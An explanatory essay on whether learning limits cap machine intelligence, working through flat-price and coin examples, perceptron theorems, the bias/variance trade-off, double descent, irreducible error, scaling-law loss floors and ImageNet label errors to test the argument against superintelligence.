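# Does intelligence have a ceiling? Arguments from the limits of learning in the debate about superintelligence

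## What a ceiling on intelligence would mean

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described such a machine and argued that it could design even better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed ever since about whether anyone could build a superintelligence. Today's AI systems get their abilities by learning from data. Some skeptics argue that such learning always levels off, so machine intelligence must level off too, perhaps not far above the human level.

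Whether that follows depends on what exactly levels off, and at what height. The mechanics of learning come first.

### How a machine fits data

Suppose a programmer wants to estimate the price of a flat from its floor area. One of the simplest models multiplies the area by one adjustable number. The training data are records of three sales: 50 square metres for 190,000 euros, 80 for 330,000 and 100 for 400,000. At 3,000 euros per square metre, the model estimates 150,000, 240,000 and 300,000, which miss the true prices by about 77,000 on average. That average miss is the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts. At 4,000 euros per square metre the loss drops to about 7,000, and at 5,000 it rises back to about 77,000. Training means changing the adjustable number until the loss is as low as possible. The learning rule is the procedure for making those changes.

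A low loss on three old sales is little evidence that a model can price other flats. A program that stored the three sales in a list would have a loss of zero but could not price a fourth flat. The programmer wants the model to generalise, which means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. The usual way to check this is to hold some cases back from training and test the model on them. If a flat of 90 square metres outside the training data sells for 350,000 euros, the model's estimate of 360,000 is off by 10,000.

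The systems behind chatbots work the same way, with billions of adjustable numbers. They are trained on text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next, so it is 3 bits if that probability was one eighth, 1 bit if it was one half, and zero if the model was certain and right. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes the main stage of training as minimising this loss over internet-scale data. Developers then train the model further by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts.

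As the flat-price program learns from more sales, its average error on new flats might fall from 40,000 euros after ten sales to 26,500 after a hundred and 25,150 after a thousand. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical. Each tenfold increase in data reduces the error by less than the one before, and the error levels off towards 25,000 euros. More sales will not reduce it below that, because two flats of the same size sell for different prices when one has a sea view.

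A floor under the loss is a ceiling on performance, a level that the predictor cannot exceed. The ceiling in this example is specific to one predictor, task and set of inputs. If the records also showed which flats have a sea view, and the model were adjusted to use that information, the average miss could fall below 25,000. A claim that "learning has a ceiling" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the learner, the task and the available information.

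### Fast learners and capable ones

Learners differ in how quickly they improve and in how good they eventually get. Capability is what a system can do after training, regardless of the resources used to train it. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

Suppose Anna and Ben take up chess. After 500 games Anna plays as well as a good club member, and she never gets any better. Ben needs 5,000 games to reach the same standard, but he keeps improving until nobody in the world can beat him. Anna is ten times as sample-efficient up to club level, but Ben ends up the more capable player, and his slower learning doesn't make him any easier to beat.

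Careers somewhat like Ben's are common at the top. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 adult top performers in sport, science, music, chess and other fields. The world's ten best chess players under 14 and the ten best adults were nearly 90% different people. Most of the world-class adults across these fields had trailed many of their peers when young. The review's examples of people who seemed less remarkable early on include the chess player Viswanathan Anand and Charles Darwin.

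The finding does not extend to young and less-than-elite performers, among whom early success generally predicts later success. The future champions had also practised their own discipline less than the rivals who finished just below them, so they improved more slowly per year, though not necessarily per hour of practice. The finding is still good evidence that, among the very best, the early pace of improvement is a poor guide to the final level.

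People use the word "intelligence" for both sides of this distinction. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) reserves it for efficiency at acquiring skills, which would favour Anna at chess. Definitions of superintelligence, by contrast, mostly concern what a system can do. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets a very high standard, defining a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

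Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with organisations instead of individuals. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would finish perhaps ten times sooner. They set a cut-off year because human performance improves with technology, and without one the experts could in principle build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem. The breadth requirement excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

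The choice of definition affects how low a ceiling must be to matter. A machine that matched the best human expert in every field but surpassed none would meet neither definition, even though no person has ever had that range of expertise.

### The argument in numbered premises

Critics seldom set their reasoning out in full. Written as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Every learner's fit to data levels off.
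2. Intelligence is, or wholly depends on, fitting data.
3. The levelling-off point is much the same for all learners and lies near the human level.

Therefore superintelligence is infeasible.

The flat-price program illustrates premise 1. Premise 2 has a strong and a weaker version. In the strong version, being intelligent just means fitting data well. In the weaker version, a system may also reason, search and plan, but only with what its data has supplied. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, states plainly that data limits intelligence "no matter its substrate", though it also grants that a machine could surpass a human.

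Premise 3 usually goes unstated, though the technology writer Kevin Kelly comes close to stating it in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). Kelly reasons that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, so reason is presumably finite too. He then asks what evidence there is "that the limit is not us", and whether it might lie only a short distance above us, but he does not assert an answer. His view also differs from the numbered argument because he denies that intelligence is a single quantity. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly expects machines to outdo people on many such dimensions, but he doesn't expect any one machine to outdo them on all.

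Without premise 3, the conclusion does not follow. Premises 1 and 2 imply that every system's intelligence has a ceiling, but on a scale where the best human scores 100, that ceiling could be 105 or 100,000.

Both halves of premise 3 are necessary. If the ceiling is near the human level for brains, or for some current machine design, but differs between learners, a different design might have a higher one. If all learners share a ceiling but it is far above the human level, humans may stop short of it for ordinary reasons, such as having only one lifetime to learn in.

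"The human level" is also ambiguous because it could mean the ability of one person or of a group. A research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, so a cap near one person's ability would not automatically cap a large group of machines working together. Under the definition that Genewein and colleagues use, anyone defending premise 3 has to place the ceiling below what such a group would need to beat an entire field of human experts.

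### Whether there is a ceiling, and how high it is

Many people who take superintelligence seriously accept that intelligence has limits. Chalmers lists "limits in intelligence space" among the obstacles to runaway growth in machine intelligence, and allows that physics and the principles of computation may impose some. But he sees little reason to think that human cognition is close to them, and he would find it surprising if evolution had happened to reach an upper bound recently. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence would be catastrophic, argue similarly in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree with Kelly that intelligence is not one quantity and that capabilities can plateau, but deny that the plateaus must be close to the human range.

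Genewein and colleagues likewise think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems are counted. They also list limits that would bind any superintelligence: the speed of light, the energy that computing requires, the time that real experiments take, the finite precision of measurement, and problems that no algorithm can solve. They note that although many of these limits are well understood, it is still not easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing, so we can be quite sure that a ceiling exists and still have almost no idea where it is.

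Scott Alexander separates the same two questions for one skill, forecasting world events, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). He thinks it should be uncontroversial that the best possible forecaster would do at least slightly better than today's best but fall short of perfection. The disagreement worth having is about where between those two points the best possible forecaster would fall.

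For some tasks, the ceiling is easy to find and lies at the human level, so premise 3 is true of them. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can force a draw, and no intelligence can do better against a perfect opponent. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. In chess, however, the ceiling is above the human level. Alexander points out that computer programs first beat the human champion in 1997 and have pulled further ahead since. A general claim about intelligence has to cover a great range of tasks, and the height of the ceiling may differ for each.

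How flat a curve looks also depends on the scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares the percentage of tasks a system gets right with the average time it runs before making a mistake. Suppose a system improves from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. In percentage points, the second gain is a tenth of the first, so progress seems to be levelling off. Measured in tasks per mistake, the same system has gone from 10 to 100 to 1,000. A curve may therefore flatten only because scores are nearing the test's maximum. At 100%, the second measure becomes infinite, although the system's improvement is finite. Ord also cautions that perfect reliability on one narrow set of tasks would not make a system as intelligent as a human in general, so a steep rise may mean little outside the test.

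Slow progress can also be mistaken for a ceiling. Chalmers distinguishes an upper limit on intelligence from cases where each improvement yields a smaller one, or where higher intelligence is possible but humans can't build it. All three might produce the same disappointing results for decades.

### What a limit can belong to

Some limits concern resources more than learning. Ord's list of ceilings includes several of these, such as the efficiency of silicon chips and the solar system having only one star to draw on. The argument about learning rests on other kinds of limits, and the flat-price program can illustrate them all.

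- The model. If small flats cost more per square metre than large ones, a single multiplier cannot capture the pattern, however many sales go into its training. Anyone can escape this limit by switching to a richer model, so finding it in one kind of system settles nothing about the rest.
- Noise in the data. With no record of the sea view, part of the variation in price looks random. This limit applies to every predictor that sees only those records, human or machine. Better records would lift it and a cleverer predictor would not.
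- The learning rule. A rule that starts at 3,000 euros per square metre and can only move in steps of 3,000 will try 6,000 and never reach 4,000. A better setting was there all along, so the levelling-off reflects a poor search, and a different rule could do better with the same model and the same data.
- The amount and kind of data. Ten thousand sales in Lisbon are a poor guide to prices in Oslo, and another ten thousand from Lisbon would hardly help. The height of this limit depends on what data a machine could obtain, which need not be the same as what humans have had.
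- The predictability of the world. The price of a flat in ten years depends on interest rates, elections and other events that perhaps no one can work out in advance. A limit of this sort would hold for a superintelligence as well as for an estate agent, but only on the questions it affects, and it leaves open how far apart the two might be on everything else.

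## Limits of one kind of model, mistaken for limits of learning

If a model with a single multiplier fits the prices of flats poorly, nobody would blame learning itself. But at least twice in the history of neural networks, people have mistaken a limit of their models for a limit on what machines can learn.

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it has one layer of weights and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Its learning rule adjusts the weights after each mistake and provably finds correct weights eventually, if any exist.

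### What one layer cannot compute

Sometimes no correct weights exist, as with exclusive-or, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, each of the four possible pairs of inputs puts a condition on a, b and t.

| First input | Second input | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | a > t |
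| 0 | 1 | 1 | b > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | a + b ≤ t |

The two middle rows give a + b > 2t. The top row requires t to be at least zero, so 2t is at least t, and a + b must exceed t. But the bottom row requires a + b to be at most t. No weights satisfy all four rows, so training cannot find any. A single-layer network can get at most three of the four rows right, which is a strict ceiling.

One extra unit removes this limit. The unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and its signal has a weight of −2. The total is then x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, a formula that appears in Liu's chapter-by-chapter account of the perceptron theorems. This equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows, so a threshold of one half separates the 1s from the 0s.

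*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) proved much more general results of this sort. Its perceptrons had units between the image and the output, but the designer fixed those units in advance, and only the final layer of weights could learn. One task was to tell whether a black figure on a grid is all in one piece. A perceptron can't do this if each fixed unit takes input from only a small patch of the image. For example, a long figure in two pieces might become connected if you redraw its left end or its right end, but not if you redraw both. For the perceptron to be right, redrawing either end alone must raise the total above the threshold. No unit takes input from both ends, so redrawing both adds the two increases together, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected, which is the same contradiction as with exclusive-or.

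Units that take input from scattered points do little better than units that take input from patches. On a 100 by 100 grid, some of them would have to take input from many hundreds of points each.

### The judgment about deeper networks

Minsky and Papert had no such theorem for networks with several layers of adjustable weights. In a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, they saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, would carry over to these networks. They called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and acknowledged that someone might still find a powerful convergence theorem.

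They did not oppose learning machines either. Their general thesis was that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure", and that part of their argument is still sound.

The book made neural networks an unpopular field for a time, according to Lehigh University's library notes on it. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) wrote that people had read the book as proof that the neural-network approach was dead, when it had demonstrated much less. Papert also conceded that there had been some hostility behind the research, and that the book had misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were the heart of the approach. By then, researchers had trained a network with an extra layer to compute exclusive-or from examples. It learned all four rows of the table, while a one-layer network can get at most three right. The training took 2,232 steps, which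 Papert found slow and laborious.

O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the "sterile" sentence the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That seems a fair, if slightly exaggerated, verdict on the hunch, but the theorems remain true. Minsky insisted on this in undated forum comments, where he also extended the limit to networks with more layers for a second time. He argued that more layers help only with exponentially greater resources, and that a network without loops cannot tell one object from several unless it has roughly as many layers as the image has points, but he admitted that he had no decent proof.

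There cannot be one, because the claim is false. Suppose the first layer marks which neighbouring black points touch. The next two layers can then mark every pair joined by a path of up to two steps, and the two after that every pair within four steps, with the distance doubling each time. Fourteen doublings cover any path on a 100-by-100 grid, so about thirty layers are enough for its 10,000 points. The number of units is very large, but it grows roughly as the cube of the number of points, not exponentially.

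### Bias and variance

Once researchers had a practical way to train networks with several layers, doubts shifted from what a network could compute to how many examples it would need. The best version of this doubt came from statistics.

Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and training the same kind of model on each. Write g(x) for the true value at x, f(x) for the prediction after training on one set, and m(x) for the average of those predictions over all the sets. The squared error on a new observation at x then averages

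noise + (m(x) − g(x))² + average of (f(x) − m(x))²

The noise is the random scatter of the new observation, and no predictor working from x can remove it. The middle term is the squared bias, which measures how far off the model is on average. The last term is the variance, which measures how much the prediction depends on the particular training set.

For example, suppose the true temperature is 10 degrees at nine o'clock, 17 at noon and 18 at three. A thermometer reads 3 degrees too high or 3 too low, with equal probability. Three models estimate the temperature at three o'clock from one reading at each of these times.

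| Model | Average estimate | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line at the mean of the readings | 15 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Best-fitting sloping line | 19 | 1 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Curve through all three readings | 18 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The sloping line does best. The flat line is too rigid to follow the temperature, and the curve follows the thermometer's errors too. (If the models were predicting a new reading instead of the true temperature, noise would add 9 to every row.) The error forms a U when plotted against the model's flexibility, and for decades textbooks taught people to look for the model at the bottom of the U.

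If we average four readings at each hour, the variances fall to a quarter. The sums become 9.75, about 2.9 and 2.25, and the curve now has the lowest. More data reduces variance but not bias, so the flat line's error never falls below 9, however many readings it gets. Somebody who had only tried flat lines might conclude that temperature is hard to learn.

### The case for building structure in

In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) used the bias/variance decomposition to argue that neural networks would not get far on hard problems by learning alone. They asked whether a general-purpose learner, given training sets of reasonable size, could make both bias and variance small on interesting problems, and answered "no rather than yes".

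A small network can represent too little, so its bias is high, while a large one can represent almost anything, so its variance is high and reducing it takes more examples. They thought the number of examples needed would be prohibitive for a task like recognising objects in real scenes, where lighting, position and background all vary. No training set would cover all the possibilities, so the network would have to extrapolate, and nothing would make it do so correctly. Faster computers would not help, because the shortage was of examples. They accepted that with unlimited data such a network would approach the best possible performance, but thought this of little practical use. In their view, designers would have to build in the important properties, and finding the right ones was a harder and more fundamental problem than learning.

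In their experiments, they trained networks on 200 small images of handwritten numerals at a time, with a fifth of the pixels flipped at random, and tested them on 600 others. As they increased the number of hidden units (those between input and output) to 24, bias fell and variance rose, except for a dip in variance among the largest networks, which they attributed to complications in the training.

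Another experiment, on clean numerals, supported their remedy. A nearest-neighbour program classifies an image by finding the most similar training images. A version that measured similarity by how much one numeral must bend to match another had much lower error than either the neural network or a version that compared pixels one by one.

The argument was careful and much more modest than the popular reading of *Perceptrons*, but it depended on variance continuing to rise as networks grow.

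### Past the point of perfect fit

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, looked at much larger models. They took 10,000 images of handwritten digits and described each with fixed, randomly chosen functions, or features. Training adjusted only the weight on each feature. As they added features, the error on new images first followed the textbook U, falling and then rising. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough freedom to fit every training image exactly but could not classify new digits at all.

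Beyond the peak, the error fell again and ended up lower than at the bottom of the U. The most accurate model in the experiment was the limiting case with infinitely many features. This pattern is called double descent. The same researchers found it in two-layer neural networks and in random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees.

Their explanation depends on which model the training procedure picks among those that fit the data. At the peak, there is essentially one way to fit the data exactly, and it usually requires wild swings between the data points. With more features than examples, there are infinitely many exact fits, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest weights, which tends to be smooth. In a demonstration with ten data points, a model with 40 features fit all ten with a jagged curve, while a model with 4,000 features fit them with a much smoother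 one. On their measure, the size of the weights fell from about 695 to 159.

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related results going back at least to 1989, so parts of this work predate Geman and colleagues' paper. Their own networks may even have been large enough to show double descent. Belkin and colleagues expect error to peak where the number of weights matches the number of examples times the number of outputs. For 200 images and ten digits, that is 2,000 weights, which a network for those small images reaches at about eight hidden units. But Geman and colleagues stopped training each network at the point of lowest error, which would hide the peak. It is hard to say whether their odd dip in variance was an early sign of the second descent, particularly as they ran the largest network only ten times.

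*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that test error alone cannot show what happens to variance, because test error can fall while variance is still rising. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) therefore measures bias and variance separately. Bias falls steadily as the network grows, while variance rises and then falls. In most of the experiments, total error simply went down as networks grew, and double descent appeared when the researchers put wrong labels into the training data.

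The decomposition behind the 1992 conclusion still holds, since it is algebra. But the assumption that variance keeps rising with flexibility was wrong, so it no longer follows that a large general-purpose network must need an impractical number of examples.

The 1992 argument's claim that designers must build in the important properties has weakened too. Convolutional networks have a built-in rule that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) reports that vision transformers, which don't have this rule strictly built in, can learn to follow it more closely than convolutional networks do.

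I would not put all of the later success down to double descent, though.

Belkin and colleagues themselves note that a data set with a million images and a thousand categories might take a billion weights to fit exactly, more than many networks trained on it had. For those networks, the old U-shaped curve may still be the better guide. Training sets also grew far beyond what researchers in 1992 would have called reasonable.

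### What a learner has to assume

One part of the older argument still holds. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6, most people expect 8. But the formula 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) also gives 2, 4 and 6, and its fourth value is 14. Multiplying the second part by a different number can produce any fourth value. All of these rules fit the data perfectly, so a learner that predicts 8 must prefer some explanations to others before it looks at the data.

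That preference is its inductive bias. In the decomposition, by contrast, "bias" means an error. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes inductive bias as a choice of prior, the probability a learner gives to each explanation in advance, and notes that in neural networks it is often implicit in design choices such as width and depth. Every learner needs an inductive bias, as researchers usually conclude from the no-free-lunch theorems.

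But an inductive bias can favour some solutions without ruling out others. Wilson recommends a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions. One test compared three polynomials for fitting curves to data: one with powers up to 2, one with powers up to 15, and one with powers up to 15 and a penalty for using the higher ones. The penalised version matched or outperformed the others on all three problems and at every amount of data. It used the higher powers only when they were needed to fit the data. In the thermometer example, such a model could stay close to a straight line with three readings and bend as more came in.

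Wilson also cites a bound that has been available for decades. Suppose a trained classifier compresses to a file of C bits, under a coding scheme chosen before anyone saw the data, and the n training cases are independent draws from the same source as the new ones. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on the training cases by no more than

√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

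With a million training cases, a file of 10,000 bits and 99% confidence, the bound is about 6 percentage points. The formula does not include the number of weights, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if what it has learned compresses well. With a file of ten million bits, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and is worthless.

It is less settled why training so often finds models that do well on new cases. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave the images in a standard data set random labels. Popular networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but could not predict the labels of new images. When trained on the true labels, the same networks did well on both the training images and new ones. Limited capacity therefore cannot explain their success, since they learned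 from the true labels despite being able to memorise random ones.

Classical theory offered a guarantee for learners restricted to a simple class of models, but, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, it never implied that a learner without the guarantee must fail. They are just as critical of the newer explanation, that training favours simple models and simple models generalise. How simple a single model is depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that connects that kind of simplicity to success on new cases. Wilson's bound does not fully provide that connection. It applies under any coding scheme fixed in advance, but it is useful only if a model stored in a short file fits the data well, which depends on the world. The mathematics of models that fit their training data perfectly and still generalise is most complete for linear regression, according to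 *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), and far less developed beyond it.

Even without a finished explanation, it is clear that people making the earlier arguments took a limit that held for one family of models and applied it to all of them. The theorems of 1969 covered networks with one layer of adjustable weights, and the rising variance of 1992 occurred in models on one side of a peak.

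## Irreducible error and the floor in scaling laws

Better models and more data got past the limits described so far, but they cannot remove the noise in the bias/variance formula. This noise sets the same ceiling for all learners with the same inputs, as premise 3 requires. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether that ceiling is near the human level. Language models are a good place to look for that evidence, because researchers have tried to measure how low their loss can go.

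### Guessing a biased coin

A coin lands heads 70% of the time, and no toss affects another. The best strategy for predicting the tosses is to call heads every time, which is right 70% of the time. Calling heads on a random 70% of tosses is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The best strategy's 30% error rate is the irreducible error, also called the Bayes error, which is the lowest error any predictor can achieve on average with the inputs it is given.

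If the guesser gives probabilities instead of calls, the loss can be measured in bits, as for language models. Giving heads 70% every time leads to an average loss of

0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits per toss

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a predictor does best by giving heads a probability of 70%. Its average loss is then 0.88 bits per toss, which is the entropy of the toss. The loss rises to 0.91 bits if it gives heads 60% and to 1.10 if it gives 90%. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has none. Any predictor's average loss is the entropy plus a penalty for the difference between its probabilities and the true ones. Learning can shrink the penalty to zero but can't change the entropy, so a superintelligence would lose 0.88 bits per toss, the same as a child who had counted enough tosses to learn the coin's probabilities.

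Now suppose that the tosses come from a machine that picks one of two coins at random each time. The red coin has two heads, and the blue one lands heads 40% of the time, which makes 70% overall. A guesser who can see the colour calls heads for red and tails for blue, and is right 80% of the time. Someone who can't see it will be right at most 70% of the time, however intelligent they are. Knowing the colour lowers the entropy to 0.49 bits, the average of zero for red and 0.97 for blue.

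The error floor depends on both the task and the inputs. For example, a model that predicts the price of a flat can have a lower floor if its inputs include whether the flat has a sea view. More inputs never raise the floor on average, since a predictor can ignore them. A machine with better sensors or more records than people may have a lower floor than they do on what looks like the same task.

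*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, splits the floor for language tasks into a "resolvable" part, which richer context can remove, and a "subjective" part, which it cannot. For example, if an editor asks for a better title for an article, it helps to know who will read it, but two editors who know the same facts may still prefer different titles.

### The formula for loss

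Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word in a text, so researchers can't calculate the floor as they can for the coin. Instead, they estimate it from how loss falls as models grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, with up to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Given ample data, each doubling of the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%.

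Their formula had no floor, so it implied that a large enough model would predict text perfectly. They knew this could not be right, because language has some entropy. They also noticed that, far beyond the sizes they had tested, their formula for computing power predicted a lower loss than their formula for data allowed. The two curves crossed at about 1.7 nats per token. (A token is a word or a fragment of one, and a nat is about 1.44 bits.) They conjectured that this might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, but stressed that the numbers were highly uncertain.

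Later that year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves with a floor to the loss of models of images, video and mathematics in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). For images of 8 by 8 pixels, the floor was about 602 nats per image, and models with a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. For language, they could not get a meaningful estimate of the floor even from the largest models of the time.

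Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula that most later work starts from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain if N and D were both infinite. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

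In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published graph, refitted the same formula and got different constants.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the team confirmed, and the published constants were rounded too coarsely. The original margins of error were also far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

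The difference changes how far a model appears to be from the floor, even when the two fits nearly agree on its total loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their constants predict a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, which is 0.25 above the floor. The re-estimate predicts 1.97, which is only 0.16 above its own floor.

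### Is the floor the entropy of text?

Hoffmann and colleagues write that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". As with the coin, loss is entropy plus a penalty, so if the penalty vanishes as N and D grow, only entropy remains. But as Henighan and colleagues point out, this assumes that an infinitely large transformer could match the true probabilities exactly. If it could not, E would also include error from the model's own limits, like the flat line's bias in the thermometer example.

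Their results on mathematics show that a fitted floor may not be the entropy of the data. Each maths problem in their tests has one right answer, so the entropy of the answer given the question is zero. Yet on problems harder than those in the training data, the fitted curves level off at 0.28 nats per token as model size grows, and at 0.14 as computing power grows. Neither figure can be the entropy of the answers, so a fitted floor may instead be a limit of the model or a mistake in the extrapolation.

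The estimated floor also depends on the formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on computer code. The one above gave a substantial floor, and a newer one, Farseer, gave a floor close to zero. The paper defends the low figure by noting that a long enough passage of code occurs only once in the data, so only one continuation follows it. That is weak support, because a long string of random digits is also unique, and its next digit is still unpredictable.

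There is better evidence that the entropy of text depends on how much of the text the predictor has already seen. In the middle of the last century, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a passage. He thought their uncertainty levelled off after about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the game with language models. On web pages, the loss was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters, though on poems it seemed to level off. Like the colour of the coin, earlier text is an extra input that lowers the floor.

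They note that their results are consistent with a conjecture that the entropy per character falls to zero as texts grow endlessly longer. But *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) reports that such estimates converge extremely slowly, so it is hard to tell whether the trend continues forever or only up to the length of the available texts.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte by extrapolating from publicly released models. (A byte is about one character of English.) The best model measured, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638. As a check, the researchers also tried 0.638 as the floor, which would mean that Kimi-K2-Base had nothing left to learn about predicting that text. After six years of such fits, researchers still largely have to assume how far the best models are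 from the floor.

### Small falls in loss, large gains in ability

Suppose a new model lowers the loss from 1.95 to 1.85 nats per token. The total loss has fallen by 5%, but a better model can reduce only the part above the floor, E. If E is 1.69, this reducible part has fallen from 0.26 to 0.16, or by 38%. If E is 1.82, it has fallen by about three quarters.

Kaplan and colleagues explain why the reducible part of the loss, its distance from the floor, is the better measure. Adding random tokens to every text would raise every model's loss by the same amount without making any model worse, and the distance from the floor would not change. In the 2026 comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of 0.682 bits per byte, which is only 7% higher than that of Kimi-K2-Base, but it is twice as far from the estimated floor.

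Even the reducible loss is an average over all tokens, most of which matter little. In a 1,000-token solution to a maths problem, a single token might decide whether the solution is right. A model that raises its probability for the correct token at that point from 10% to 90% lowers its average loss over the solution by about 0.002 nats.

Gopher, an earlier model, was four times as large as Chinchilla but had trained on about a fifth of the text, with roughly the same amount of computation. The 2022 constants imply losses of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of 3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in subjects from law to virology, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points higher than Gopher.

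Henighan and colleagues took models trained to generate small images and trained them further to classify photographs. As the models grew, their loss at generating images flattened near its floor, but their classification errors kept falling along a power law. The researchers suggest that much of the meaning in an image may lie in the "last few bits" a model learns as its loss nears that floor.

Among models trained on the same data, loss tracks capability closely, even across different sizes and designs, according to work reviewed in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). But *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models with the same loss can perform differently on the same task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined existing data on predicting task scores from loss and found a close fit to a linear trend only 39% of the time.

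These findings make it reasonable to use loss to compare similar models, but risky to use it to predict what a model at the floor could do. The floor limits how well any person or model can predict which words people will write, and its height does not depend on how well people do at this task. A model that reached the floor still could not predict with certainty whether a writer would choose "big" or "large", but it might be able to prove a theorem that no human could.

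### Wrong answers in the answer key

Scores on a test can also level off because the test is faulty. For years, researchers measured progress in computer vision with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had people recheck the labels of its 50,000 test images wherever a group of models predicted something different from the label.

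They found that many photographs show more than one object, although the answer key accepts only one label. They also found that some labels are wrong, such as "quill" for a feather boa, and that some categories are practically the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

Measured against the corrected labels, the original labels for these images were only 90.02% accurate. Two of the models were slightly more accurate than the original labels, at about 90.5%, and a combination of three models reached 91.2%.

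Errors in an answer key create a false ceiling. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, a perfect system scores about 90%. A system that actually makes mistakes on 2% of images scores about 88%, and one that makes mistakes on 0.1% scores just under 90%. The second system makes one-twentieth as many mistakes, but on a graph of scores, progress would seem to have stopped.

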